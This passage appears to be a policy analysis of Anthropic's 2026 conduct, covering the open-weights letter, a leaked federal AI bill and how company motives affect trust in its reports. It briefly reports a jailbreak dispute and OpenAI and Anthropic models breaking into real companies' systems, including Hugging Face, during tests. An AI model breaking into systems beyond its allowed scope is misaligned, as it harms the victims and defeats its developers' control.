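In its defense, Anthropic described the problem as a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. Those may well be fair points. But Anthropic gave less of this context three months later, when it blamed Z.ai's "lax safeguards" for a weakness that open-weight models share.

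### The open-weights letter

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower cost, and some officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging them not to. According to PPC Land, 77 organizations signed it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among them. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

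In a July 27 post on Anthropic's website, Amodei answered that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Ten days earlier, Decker had claimed, without giving a source, that Anthropic wanted to lock Americans out of Chinese AI products.

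Amodei did ask for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defense would take years.

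All three measures could hurt Chinese open-weight developers, so Amodei's denial doesn't fully answer LeCun. The effect depends largely on what the tests measure. An open model and a closed one with the same abilities would get the same result if the tests measured only abilities, but the open model would do worse if they also counted safeguards, because users can remove its safeguards. Amodei wrote that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, but he didn't say whether the tests should count safeguards.

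Signing would have easily won Anthropic goodwill. Google and OpenAI signed, though they also sell closed models, and about three weeks later OpenAI's Brockman issued his warning about open-weight models. Anthropic accepted bad publicity shortly before its share sale rather than endorse claims it thought were wrong, which suggests sincerity. But it depends on selling closed models far more than Google does, so commercial interest would also explain the refusal.

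Many people at competing companies share Anthropic's general concern about AI, even though their employers rejected its position on open models. On July 28, 1,324 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Willison (2026). The signatories wanted the government to help develop ways to control the speed of AI development.

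### The leaked bill

On October 16, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal law. The draft was surprisingly weak, even though it was the obvious place for Anthropic to ask for strict rules that only it could meet, if it wanted them.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Outside evaluators would examine frontier developers, and the developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

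*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Shakeel Hashim, 2026) explained why safety advocates objected to the bill. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm to the developer but wouldn't be required by the draft to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators would need no license, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

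The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic had supported. Hashim thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of Congress had introduced in July. But he preferred the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had been making since June. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the part on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

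Hashim thought Anthropic, which the government had recently targeted, wrote the draft to protect itself. The timing supports him. In his June essay, published just before the restrictions, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks. Four months later, his company's draft made that power hard to use. Anthropic may also have believed that Congress would not pass anything stronger.

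Self-interest explains the draft well, though it is a different kind from the one LeCun and Sacks described. They expected Anthropic to seek rules too strict for its competitors. The policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 worried more that companies would get weak rules, and this draft is closer to what they feared.

### Reporting their own models' break-ins

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. The New York Post, citing industry insiders, claimed that the two companies had oversold these "rogue AI" incidents to get rules that would keep out competitors. In *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, Hussain (2026) added that the order of events suggested a planned publicity campaign.

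The dates in that article suggest that the disclosures were not a coordinated campaign to restrict open-weight models. Hugging Face, the victim, reported its break-in first, on July 16. OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21, and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30. Hugging Face also distributes open-weight models, so it would be an unlikely partner in such a campaign.

The criticism of the companies' framing is more convincing. Abhi Kumar, a co-founder of the company Voice AI, thought the OpenAI case looked more like a badly secured test than a machine "waking up". Both descriptions can be accurate, but the remedies differ. The whole industry may need new rules if AI is going rogue, whereas a company that failed to secure its test should answer for that itself.

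The disclosures have harmed AI companies, which now face lawsuits over losing control of their models, Hiscott and Hendrycks reported. OpenAI had little choice but to disclose once Hugging Face had done so publicly. Anthropic had more choice, and its report is some of the best evidence that it publicizes its own failures as well as its competitors'. The report also helped Anthropic's case for regulation, so publishing it was both honest and in the company's interest.

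### What a motive can tell the reader

Anthropic's opponents have financial interests too. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander. Sacks has invested in Meta and xAI, according to Transformer. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. Rejecting arguments because the people making them have a financial interest would mean rejecting almost every argument in this debate.

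A company's motive affects how much readers can learn from its word alone. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about a rival is equally likely to be true or false. If the company would publish the claim only when it was true, the reader could be sure of it once it was published. If the company would publish it either way, the probability would stay at 50%. So even a reader who completely distrusts Anthropic has no reason to believe the opposite of what it reports. That reader would need other evidence, such as a government test, to judge the claim.

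Motives matter more for what a company chooses to publish. Imagine that two companies' models are equally good overall, and that one company runs ten independent tests, each as likely to favor its own model as the rival's. The chance that at least three favor its own model is

1 − (1 + 10 + 45)/1024 ≈ 95%.

The company could publish those three tests and withhold the other seven. Every published figure would be true, but the omission would still mislead readers. Repeating the three tests might only confirm the published figures without revealing what was left out.

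Selection of this kind doesn't require dishonesty. People who sincerely believe that Chinese AI is dangerous will test Chinese models more often and consider the bad results more important. Leicht thinks Anthropic has an incentive to release its most worrying findings, although AI companies also have some reason not to raise false alarms, which can hurt their own industry. He would like Anthropic to do less political campaigning so that more people trust its data.

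A reader who suspects Anthropic's motives can ask what else it tested and what it left out, such as American open-weight models in its report on GLM-5.3.
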